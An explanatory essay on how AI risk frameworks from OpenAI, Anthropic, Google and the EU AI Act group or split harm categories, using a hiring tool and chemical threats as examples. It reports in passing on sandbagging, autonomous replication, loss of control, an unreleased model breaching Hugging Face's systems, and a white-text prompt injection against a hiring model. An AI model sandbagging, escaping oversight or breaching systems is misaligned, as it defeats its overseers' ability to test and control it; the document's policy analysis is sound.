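# Lumping and splitting harm categories in AI risk frameworks

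## What a harm category does in a risk framework

An AI risk framework is a document that groups the harms an AI system might cause, or help someone cause, and sets out what people must do about each group. Governments write frameworks as laws or guidance, and AI companies write them as policies for their own models. A harm category is one of these groups, a named class of harm, use or capability with its own test, threshold or duty.

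Drafters decide how many harm categories a framework has and where their boundaries lie. Lumping means putting harms that could stand apart under one category, with one test or one set of duties. Splitting means giving parts of one category separate tests, thresholds or duties. The terms come from naturalists. In a letter to J. D. Hooker of 1 August 1857, Darwin wrote that "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers", meaning taxonomists who formed many genera, species and varieties, and taxonomists who grouped diverse forms as one. Another naturalist, Edward Newman, had contrasted "hair-splitting" with "lumping" in print twelve years earlier. Lumping two species changes only the catalogue, but a regulator who lumps two harms changes what engineers have to test and who is responsible for the result.

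### From a category to a duty

A harm category defines what counts as a particular kind of harm, and the framework ties that category to a threshold, an evaluation and a duty. The threshold is the level of capability, severity or effect at which duties begin. The evaluation is the planned test of whether a model or system has reached that level. If it has, some person or body must carry out the duty or sign it off. Moving a harm from one category to another can change the threshold, the evaluation, the duty or who is responsible for it.

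OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, has a category called "Biological and Chemical", which would include a language model's ability to explain how to make and spread a toxic chemical. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human involvement.

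OpenAI looks for these abilities with automated tests that have preset warning scores and, where needed, with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. At the High level, it must have strong security and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

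OpenAI explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biology tests, and uses their results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats can do more damage than chemical ones. Grouping the two therefore means that a model's skill with toxic chemicals is rated largely from questions about biology. This matters little if the two skills rise together from model to model, but otherwise a model could become dangerous in chemistry while its biology scores stay low. To catch this, someone on the Safety Advisory Group would have to suspect the problem and ask for a deep dive.

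OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model to meet a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity, and ties stronger safeguards to that finding. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework. The 2025 wording is therefore a better guide to how a harm category leads to duties than to what OpenAI will require next.

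### One chemical, four places to file it

A developer with a separate category for chemical weapons would have to write chemistry tests and choose a threshold for chemistry. None of the three leading developers has such a category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also keeps chemical and biological weapons together, but it splits them by novelty rather than by type of agent. Help with a known poison, for example, counts as "non-novel". The non-novel threshold is significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree, and the duties include filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls and security against theft of the model. The "novel" threshold covers models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists in making weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic plans protections for these models that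 are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses.

Filing the same ability under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials) changes its legal setting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance framework, a second document in which a developer shows how it meets a particular law or code. Its CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks, and the harms in its scope include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chemical release that killed 200 people and injured few others would qualify here but fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. The capability levels, however, repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so the tests may well be the same. One OpenAI company is responsible under California law, and another, in Ireland, is responsible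 under the EU's Code of Practice.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies CBRN risks as a type of misuse, which it defines as threat actors using deployed or stolen models to cause harm. For misuse, Google requires deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring, only when it releases a model externally. For risks from a model's ability to do AI research, it also requires them for high-risk use inside the company. A risk's category therefore determines whether these safeguards must be in place before Google's staff use the model in high-risk ways.

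Misuse also requires someone who intends harm. If a person follows a chatbot's bad advice, mixes two cleaning products and fills the bathroom with toxic gas, there is no threat actor. A product-safety filing would start with a case like this. The sensible test would be whether the model answers correctly and warns the user, the fault would be the model's poor knowledge of chemistry, and a single injury would matter. Safeguards against misuse and accidents can conflict. A filter that refuses all talk of toxic gases hinders a poisoner, but it also withholds the warning from someone about to mix cleaning products.

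### What drafters can sort by

These filings differ because each rests on a different sorting principle, and there are at least five to choose from.

- Who is harmed. A drafter might separate harm to users from harm to bystanders, or single out groups for whom a system works less well.
- The kind of harm. CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.
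- The area of use, such as hiring, policing or credit.
- The model's capability, which is how OpenAI arrives at its categories.
- The cause. Google's line between misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) is of this sort.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and tried to unify them. They ended up with two schemes because causes and hazards did not map onto each other. One scheme sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The other sorts them by hazard into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The toxic chemical could plausibly go into five of these subdomains: toxic content, misleading information, weapons development, unsafe use, and dangerous capabilities. The team coded 34% of the risks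 as intentional and 35% as unintentional, so a framework that covered only deliberate misuse would leave out at least a third of the risks they collected.

Slattery and colleagues also found that classifications use the same terms, such as "privacy", to mean different things. Even the meanings of "risk" and "harm" vary. Pownall and Kanayama (*Risks vs. Harms*, 2025) reserve "harm" for damage that has already happened, and point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe causes no damage until something else goes wrong.

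Developers' documents also use the same labels for different things, and there the differences affect duties. OpenAI uses "tracked" for the categories it watches most closely, while Google uses it for capability levels that mark risks below its most serious ones. Google's "critical" capability level is the point at which an unprotected model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, which seems closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for things like existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt the definition in California's statute. The name of the CBRN category in OpenAI's compliance framework covers four kinds of weapon, but the category's two upper capability tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. Anyone comparing two frameworks has to compare definitions and thresholds, because matching labels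 are weak evidence of matching meanings.

### Three families of framework

The EU AI Act is a binding regulation that applies directly in every member state. It places duties on companies that provide, import, distribute or deploy AI systems in the EU, and it sorts those systems mainly by intended purpose, using predefined lists. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that the kinds of demands the Act makes have stayed steady but their timing has changed: negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU law already covers. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. The European Commission released a Code of Practice for the makers of these models in July 2025. In their statement in *AI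 Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

US federal guidance on AI is binding for agencies and voluntary for companies. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the White House, issues memoranda governing agencies' own use of AI. Since April 2025 these have put every use that needs minimum safeguards into a single class, high-impact AI. Companies can adopt the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework has no list of high-risk systems, although a profile NIST added in 2024 names twelve risk areas for generative AI. An organisation that adopts the framework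 measures risk in context and repeats the measurement over a system's life. In Dhiman's view, no table of equivalents can remove the mismatch between this approach and the EU's, because a system can be on the EU's list whatever its measured risk.

The developers' own documents, known as frontier safety frameworks, cover severe risks from a company's most capable models. Each company promises to follow its own framework, and most of the frameworks sort risks mainly by capability. Law has begun to shape them. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance framework in May with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code in mind, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A smaller developer can start from a template that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew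 mainly from the EU Code. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, which is a reason not to assume that a developer that complies with the Code is safe enough.

### Merging, narrowing and dropping

Harm categories in a framework can be merged, narrowed or dropped. Merging combines two categories into one, so every harm in either still has a category, but a separate test or duty may disappear. Narrowing keeps a category but takes some harms out of it. Dropping removes the category and its duties, unless another rule imposes them. Readers tend to describe any shorter list of categories as the result of merging, even when a category has been dropped.

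OpenAI's framework covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy in December 2023, and the April 2025 version has three categories instead of four. OpenAI narrowed CBRN to biological and chemical threats and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a list of research topics, which it studies without set thresholds. It dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to product rules and monitoring. It split model autonomy, keeping the part about AI improving itself and moving the rest to the research list. OpenAI merged none of its categories, whereas the US memoranda of April 2025 merged two classes, one for uses that affect people's rights and one for uses that affect their safety.

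Following one harm through both versions makes it possible to tell these changes apart. Help with a nuclear weapon had a threshold in 2023 and has none in 2025, whatever the categories are called. This method also reveals changes that don't affect the list of categories. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May but kept the category, so comparing headings would miss the change.

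Someone who has to draw boundaries, or judge a set already drawn, faces a series of questions, and the early answers limit the later ones:

1. What should the categories sort by?
2. Which harms deserve a category of their own, and which can other rules handle?
3. When two categories overlap, should they merge, and what would each lose?
4. How finely should a category divide before pooled test results start to hide a dangerous part?
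5. What evaluation would show that a model or system has reached the threshold?
6. How will anyone notice a serious risk that fits none of the categories?
7. How much work does each category create, and for whom?

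## Choosing what to sort by: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not sort AI systems by a single criterion. Summaries of the law usually show a pyramid of risk, with a few banned systems at the top and many unregulated ones at the bottom, which implies that systems are sorted by how dangerous they are. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk", the usual name for systems with disclosure duties, is not a separate level. The smaller count fits the text better, because a high-risk system that talks to people has to meet both the high-risk duties and the disclosure duties, and the four-level pyramid would put it on only one level.

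### Five lists in one law

The law is easier to follow as five lists, each with its own condition for entry and its own consequences.

| Part of the Act | What puts a case in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | A practice on the list, such as social scoring, or inferring people's emotions at work or school | Nobody may sell or use AI for it in the EU |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | AI that is a product such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety part of one, if EU product law already requires an outside body to check it | High-risk duties, alongside the existing product rules |
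| Areas of use (Annex III) | An intended use on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and policing | High-risk duties, with most makers checking their own compliance |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | AI that talks to people, generates media, reads emotions or categorises people by biometric data | Telling people, or marking the content |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure |

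Article 5 sorts by practice, Annex I by the product the AI is part of, Annex III by area and purpose, Article 50 mainly by how the public encounters a system, and the rules for AI models by capability. Gasiola and colleagues call a system on none of these lists minimal risk, a leftover class for which the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Annex I and Annex III lead to the same duties, set out in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and, in a single article, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that makes AI for surgical robots must therefore comply with the same seven articles as a company whose software marks school exams. This is the largest piece of lumping in the Act, though how much a company must do to meet each duty depends on the system's purpose and actual risks.

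Purpose can also move a system from the prohibited list to the high-risk list, even when the intrusion is the same. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the ban on employers using AI to infer workers' emotions has an exception for medical and security purposes, and that systems that qualify are classed as high-risk. They interpret this as legislators weighing the harm against the value of the purpose. Some bans also leave part of the sorting to companies. The Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only if doing so causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a company has to estimate the harm in each case.

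### A hiring tool, part by part

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that ranks candidates, looks for excitement or embarrassment in their video interviews, and answers applicants' questions in a chat window.

The Act bans the video feature. Its ban on inferring emotions covers the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend that to job applicants. The vendor may not sell the feature for this purpose, and the employer may not use it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Software may detect a smile, which is a visible expression, but it may not infer that the candidate is happy. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, so detecting them falls outside the ban. Inferring mood only from what someone writes also falls outside it, because the Commission reads the ban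 as limited to biometric data such as faces and voices. If the vendor dropped the video feature and guessed at applicants' enthusiasm from their cover letters, Article 5 would no longer cover the tool, though applicants might find the guess just as intrusive.

Ranking candidates makes the tool high-risk, because the employment entry in Annex III covers software for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The vendor must meet Articles 9 to 15 and check its own compliance before selling the tool. The employer must tell candidates that it is using the tool and must have competent people oversee it.

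If the chat window only answers questions about the office address or the holiday allowance, the vendor just has to make sure applicants know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If it asks screening questions and passes the answers to the ranking software, it is helping to evaluate candidates, so the high-risk duties apply as well as the disclosure duty.

The vendor's product probably runs on a large language model that the vendor did not build. The model's maker may have duties under the general-purpose rules, which apply whether customers use the model for hiring or for recipes. Those duties stay with the maker when the vendor uses the model, and supplying it does not make the maker responsible for the hiring duties.

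Annex I is the only list that does not apply to the tool, unless the vendor claims that the tool diagnoses anxiety, which would make it a medical device.

The rules for each part of the tool also take effect at different times. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since February 2025 and the chat disclosure duty since August 2026, but the postponed duties for ranking start only in December 2027. Until then, the part that decides who gets an interview has the fewest duties under the Act, although data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

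### The way out of Annex III

A use on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can take its system out of the class if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, each of which a hiring product could plausibly meet with some component:

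- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common layout.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human judgment without proper review. An example is flagging a decision that looks out of line with a recruiter's usual practice.
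- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating foreign certificates.

This exemption is not available to Annex III systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their performance at work. Ranking candidates clearly fits this definition, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The rule can also cover less obvious components. If the employer uses the pattern detector to judge how well its recruiters work, the software is profiling the recruiters.

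A provider can take its system out of the high-risk class without anyone's approval, but it must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which companies adjust the features the assessment measures to get into a lower class. They add that the Commission has presented no method for calculating risk in its original impact assessment or its recent guidelines. A vendor could, for instance, replace its ranked list of applicants with highlighted passages on each CV and call the result preparatory work. The profiling rule makes that harder, because highlighting whatever predicts a good employee still evaluates the person. A rule based on what software does with personal data seems harder to evade than one based on the vendor's own estimate of harm.

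Article 7 lets the Commission add or modify uses on the list by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, and it can amend the four exit conditions. Adding a ninth area requires a change to the Act itself. AI companions, for example, fit none of the eight areas very well, so the Commission probably could not add them on its own, however harmful they turned out to be.

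### Whether companies can classify their own systems

Because the Act leaves this much to providers, it depends on their being able to tell which class their systems are in. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, ran the best-known test of this. It classified 106 systems from various business functions against the draft Act. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in the low-risk class, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% for the whole market in its impact assessment. Employment was among the areas with the most unclear cases.

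The study is now partly out of date. Legislators later rewrote the exit conditions, and the profiling rule settles some cases that must have looked doubtful in 2023. The 106 systems were also a selection, so the shares don't carry over to all AI in Europe. But the people sorting them were specialists with time to do it, and it seems unlikely that a small software vendor would have been more certain. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of uses that are and aren't high-risk. These will most help vendors whose product resembles one of the examples.

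Schnitzer and colleagues' study of the Act's high-risk duties provides some related evidence on how far trained readers agree about its text. Four AI engineers and researchers labeled each duty using shared instructions, which the team had refined over several practice rounds. Their agreement on whether a duty addressed a risk specific to AI was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which barely counts as substantial by the usual convention. For one pair, it was only 0.46. All four worked at the same institution, so a lawyer and an engineer at different companies might well agree less.

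### What the high-risk duties join and separate

That study also gives the clearest view of lumping within the duties themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues divided the text of Articles 8 to 15 into single obligations, starting a new one at each "shall" or "must". Of the 111 candidates, they kept the 87 that create a duty of their own for companies. Of these, 27 address risks specific to AI, 40 prescribe a process and 20 require documents. All 18 obligations in Article 9, on risk management, prescribe a process. Providers have to identify the foreseeable risks of their systems themselves, and the later articles name only some of those risks.

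The team then drew up a list of 40 AI-specific sources of risk from the wording of the duties. Seventeen concern data, 13 concern how people and AI work together, and the ten technical ones all come from Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. The article names particular cybersecurity attacks, such as poisoning the training data or feeding the model deceptive inputs, but it states accuracy and robustness only as general requirements, which standards bodies are supposed to fill in. Schnitzer and colleagues also found no explicit mention of distribution shift, where the cases a system handles in use come to differ from those it was trained on. This is one of the most familiar ways for a hiring model to go wrong, for instance when a job changes and the model still selects for outdated skills.

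For the hiring tool, Article 15 raises at least three questions. Do the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job? Does a candidate's rank change when the same CV arrives in a different file format? Can an applicant get to the top by hiding an instruction to the model in white text? Each question needs its own test, and probably its own specialist, and a good result on one is very weak evidence about the others. Putting them under one heading does no harm as long as the vendor reports three results and nobody averages them into a single score for "technical quality".

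Even one phrase in Article 15, the requirement to protect against attacks on confidentiality, can cover failures that deserve different thresholds. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from an AI auditing company, connects this requirement to leaks of personal data and divides the leaks by how they happen. A model may reveal something a user typed earlier, or it may reproduce personal data from its training. The auditors give the first kind the worst severity rating when it happens in 60% of trials, and the second at 30%, on the ground that people whose data was in the training set have no idea they are exposed. They complain that Articles 9 to 15 offer little guidance on how to break "accuracy" or "fairness" into things an auditor can measure.

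Discrimination, by contrast, is split across three articles in the list of 40 sources. Bias in the data comes from Article 10, harmful bias in the model comes from a duty in Article 13 to describe how the system performs for particular groups, and bias that reinforces itself comes from Article 15. None of these articles specifies the obvious test for a ranking tool, which is to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the ranks. A vendor would have to derive that test from the general duty in Article 9 to look for risks to fundamental rights.

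### How the Code of Practice went from six risks to four

The rules for general-purpose models sort by capability, and they give discrimination less weight. The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on areas such as health, security or fundamental rights. The Act leaves the listing of these risks to the independent experts who drafted the Code of Practice. The final version of the Code, from July 2025, contains two lists.

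*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, first lists five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They acknowledge that the types overlap. A company that signs the Code uses these types to compile its own list of candidate risks, drawing on examples that range from major accidents and loss of privacy to non-human welfare and the concentration of power. It then decides which candidates are systemic. To qualify, a risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, matter to the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

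The second list contains the four specified systemic risks, from CBRN to harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess regardless of its own view of them. The list binds only companies that signed the Code, which Meta declined to do (CSET, 2025). Non-signatories still have to assess systemic risks under the Act, but they don't have to use the Code's list.

The mandatory list began with six categories. The table follows each through the drafts of November and December 2024 to the final text.

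| Harm | First draft | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| CBRN | Weapons attacks | Weapons attacks | Attacks or accidents |
| Losing control of a model | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research | A category of its own | An example under loss of human oversight | A possible source of risk, and partly under loss of control |
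| Manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation, including misinformation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | No category; an example to consider and a possible source of risk |

The November draft warned that models doing AI research could speed up development in unpredictable ways. In December the drafters merged this risk into the category for loss of human oversight. They gave no reason for this change, but they did explain that a capability is not a risk in itself, and automating research is a capability. The merger makes sense if the main danger is that people lose track of what successive models are doing. It fits less well if the danger is that one company pulls far ahead of everyone else while keeping full control of its models. That danger now comes under concentration of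 power, which a signatory has to consider but may decide to leave out.

The drafters narrowed the manipulation category in one way and widened it in another. The first version included misinformation in general and even the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The final category requires strategic distortion of what people believe or do, so a chatbot that merely leads many students to write similar essays no longer belongs there. But it also covers manipulation of a few powerful decision-makers, whereas the December version required manipulation on a large scale.

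### How discrimination lost its place

The third draft, published in March 2025, removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Civil society had pushed the other way, with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asking the drafters to broaden the category and drop the words "large-scale". In December 2024 the drafters kept those words, moved "illegal" from the definition into the category's name, and excluded deliberate misuse. They also attributed the risk to a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies, although the Act defines systemic risk in terms of capabilities. That wording probably made the category easier to remove three months later.

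The drafters' stated reason was that risks such as discrimination and privacy are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also applied the definition strictly. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories had to select a risk outside the mandatory list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Risk tiers, the preset levels for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, became mandatory only for the risks on the main list, according to a drafters' note quoted in the Tech Policy Press article *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The article also reports that a participant at a workshop for civil society spoke of the need to reduce the burden on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

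CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined the other laws one by one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated gatekeepers and doesn't require them to assess fundamental rights. How data protection law applies to AI models is still decided case by case. The AI Act's own high-risk duties apply to systems, and a system built on a powerful model may not be high-risk. If it is, its provider only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, which may not include a bias inside someone else's model. CDT (2025) also published a joint letter from civil society groups, who argued that the Act requires model makers to address systemic risks regardless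 of anyone else's duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set standards once instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one.

CDT also responded to the strict definition, citing research on prejudice against African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for current models, this kind of discrimination grows with capability and would seem to meet the drafters' test. But the research predates today's models and covers only one dialect, so it supports requiring companies to check for the effect more than it supports concluding that the effect persists.

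CDT's objection is much stronger for a salary-advice chatbot than for a hiring tool built on the same model. Suppose the model marks down job applicants who write in a regional or minority dialect, and the chatbot suggests lower salaries to the same people. Hiring is in Annex III, so the hiring tool's vendor has to look for risks of this kind, and the drafters' reason is a fair one here. But if the vendor trained no model of its own, the data duties in Article 10 cover only its test data, so it can discover the bias but may be unable to fix it. Salary advice is on no high-risk list, so the chatbot's provider only has to disclose that the chatbot is an AI.

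The final Code restores a little of what the third draft removed. Samwald and colleagues include non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their candidate risks, and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of risk. Harmful manipulation now includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. But a risk outside the four must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and each company judges this for its own model. If a company finds that its newest model is no more biased than older, weaker ones, it can reasonably argue for leaving discrimination off its list.

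## Deciding which harms get a category: the AI developers' frameworks

The EU Code's drafters took discrimination off its mandatory list because they thought other laws dealt with it better. AI developers make the same kind of choice for their own frameworks, without a legislature to overrule them. Google says only that early research suggests its four areas are the most likely sources of severe risk. OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to decide which harms get a category.

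### OpenAI's five entry tests

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set five criteria for tracked categories, which are capability areas with defined thresholds and required safeguards. In setting them, it drew partly on a similar document from Meta.

- Plausible. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This keeps out fears that nobody can turn into a sequence of events.
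- Measurable. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. This keeps out risks that depend mostly on how the public reacts to a model, and risks that the company has no means of testing.
- Severe. The harm must reach the framework's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most crimes and accidents fall below it, and OpenAI leaves those to its other safety work.
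- Net new. People could not already cause the harm with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, for the same cost or with the same kind of attacker. This keeps out anything a search engine already made easy.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it. This keeps out damage that builds slowly enough for people to notice and correct.

A risk has to pass all five tests to make the list. AI-run investment scams, for example, have an obvious path to harm, and it is possible to measure how convincing a model's messages are. Worldwide losses might conceivably reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and in 2021 nobody could hold a million tailored conversations at once. Scams would probably fail only the last test, because victims lose their money over weeks or months, and banks and police can do something about it. The result of the fifth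 test therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI expects other institutions to cope.

Because OpenAI's fourth test uses a fixed year as its baseline, a danger still counts as new after a competitor releases a model that poses it. Google similarly measures help with misuse against a world without generative AI, but it considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

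Capabilities that fail one of OpenAI's tests for a tracked category but could still contribute to severe harm may become research categories. OpenAI studies how these capabilities could cause harm, tries to develop ways to measure them and shares summaries of what it learns. There are five research categories, each with a possible response. For sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper estimate of the score if it can't get the model to show its full ability. For autonomous replication, where a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources without help, the listed response is to make it a tracked category.

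### The nuclear and radiological case

Nuclear and radiological threats are on the research list, while biological and chemical threats have thresholds. OpenAI did not say which test the nuclear group failed, but readers can infer an answer from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later. The framework explains that much of the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It adds that a bomb maker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which are very hard to get.

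A nuclear explosion is clearly severe and instantaneous, and a small group's ability to build a bomb would be new. The causal path is weaker because a chatbot's advice does not produce enriched uranium, but physical barriers don't remove it. Nuclear risk most clearly fails on measurability. To test whether a model can help design a weapon, an evaluator needs an answer key and questions that separate real designs from plausible nonsense. A company without access to classified information could write a quiz from public textbooks, but a high score would mainly show that the model had learned the textbook material. Biology is easier to test because much of the relevant work is published and evaluators can watch people attempt harmless versions of it in an ordinary laboratory.

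This reasoning suits nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. It needs no fissile material, and hospitals and factories use suitable sources. Much less of the knowledge is secret, so a company could probably write a reasonable test. Severity is a better reason to leave radiological threats out, because a dirty bomb would probably kill few people directly, although closing and cleaning a city centre could be extremely expensive. OpenAI puts both threats in one research category and gives reasons that mostly concern nuclear weapons. If it had separated them, it would have needed to say which criterion radiological threats fail.

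For now, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking account of the rules on classified information. This is sensible because government laboratories can run tests that a company can't. It also means the decision to act depends on those consultations, whereas for a biological threat it would start from a published threshold.

Anthropic has also narrowed its weapons category. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the weapons thresholds in its current policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear work might come under a different threshold, for AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic is currently testing only for the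 automation of AI research.

Google still puts all four kinds of weapon under a single critical capability level. A model reaches that level if, in a set of "reference scenarios", it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Nuclear threats therefore come under a threshold at Google but only a research category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This is only weak evidence that Google tests for them more thoroughly, because Google doesn't say in its framework whether any of the scenarios is nuclear.

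### Whether a risk has to be measurable

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that defending only against risks people can specify will fail. The tests for plausibility and measurability depend on what people can foresee. A model that is better than human experts at finding ways to attack a system may well find one that no expert wrote down. Threats that specialists have studied for decades also pass the tests more easily, so the least understood risks tend to get the weakest protection.

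Developers still have a good practical reason to require measurability. A threshold is useful because staff and outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it, which they can't clearly do if nobody can measure the capability. Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the replacement threshold in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

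Anthropic's response to the problem gives Mowshowitz some support, however. It kept the category but changed the duty attached to it. Because it didn't want to rely only on those judgments, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI responds to sandbagging similarly, by assuming the worse case when it can't get a reliable score. Requiring a harm to be measurable seems reasonable for a threshold that depends on test results, but being unable to measure it seems a poor reason for having no duty at all. A developer could require a written safety argument, or block certain requests, without first knowing how to score the danger.

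In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such a breach requires hacking skill, which OpenAI tracks. It may also require acting for a long time without direction or getting around safeguards, both of which OpenAI had left on its research list. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This suggests that OpenAI no longer considers its 2025 list sufficient. It doesn't prove that the five tests caused the failure, because even if OpenAI had tracked autonomy, it might have set the threshold too high to catch this model.

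### Five lists from three companies

In late September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It has not simply replaced that list with a new one. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed its July 2026 policy as current.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two lists of harm categories, one in a voluntary policy and one in a compliance framework. Anthropic (2026) describes its voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that differs from the law. Google's list comes from a single framework.

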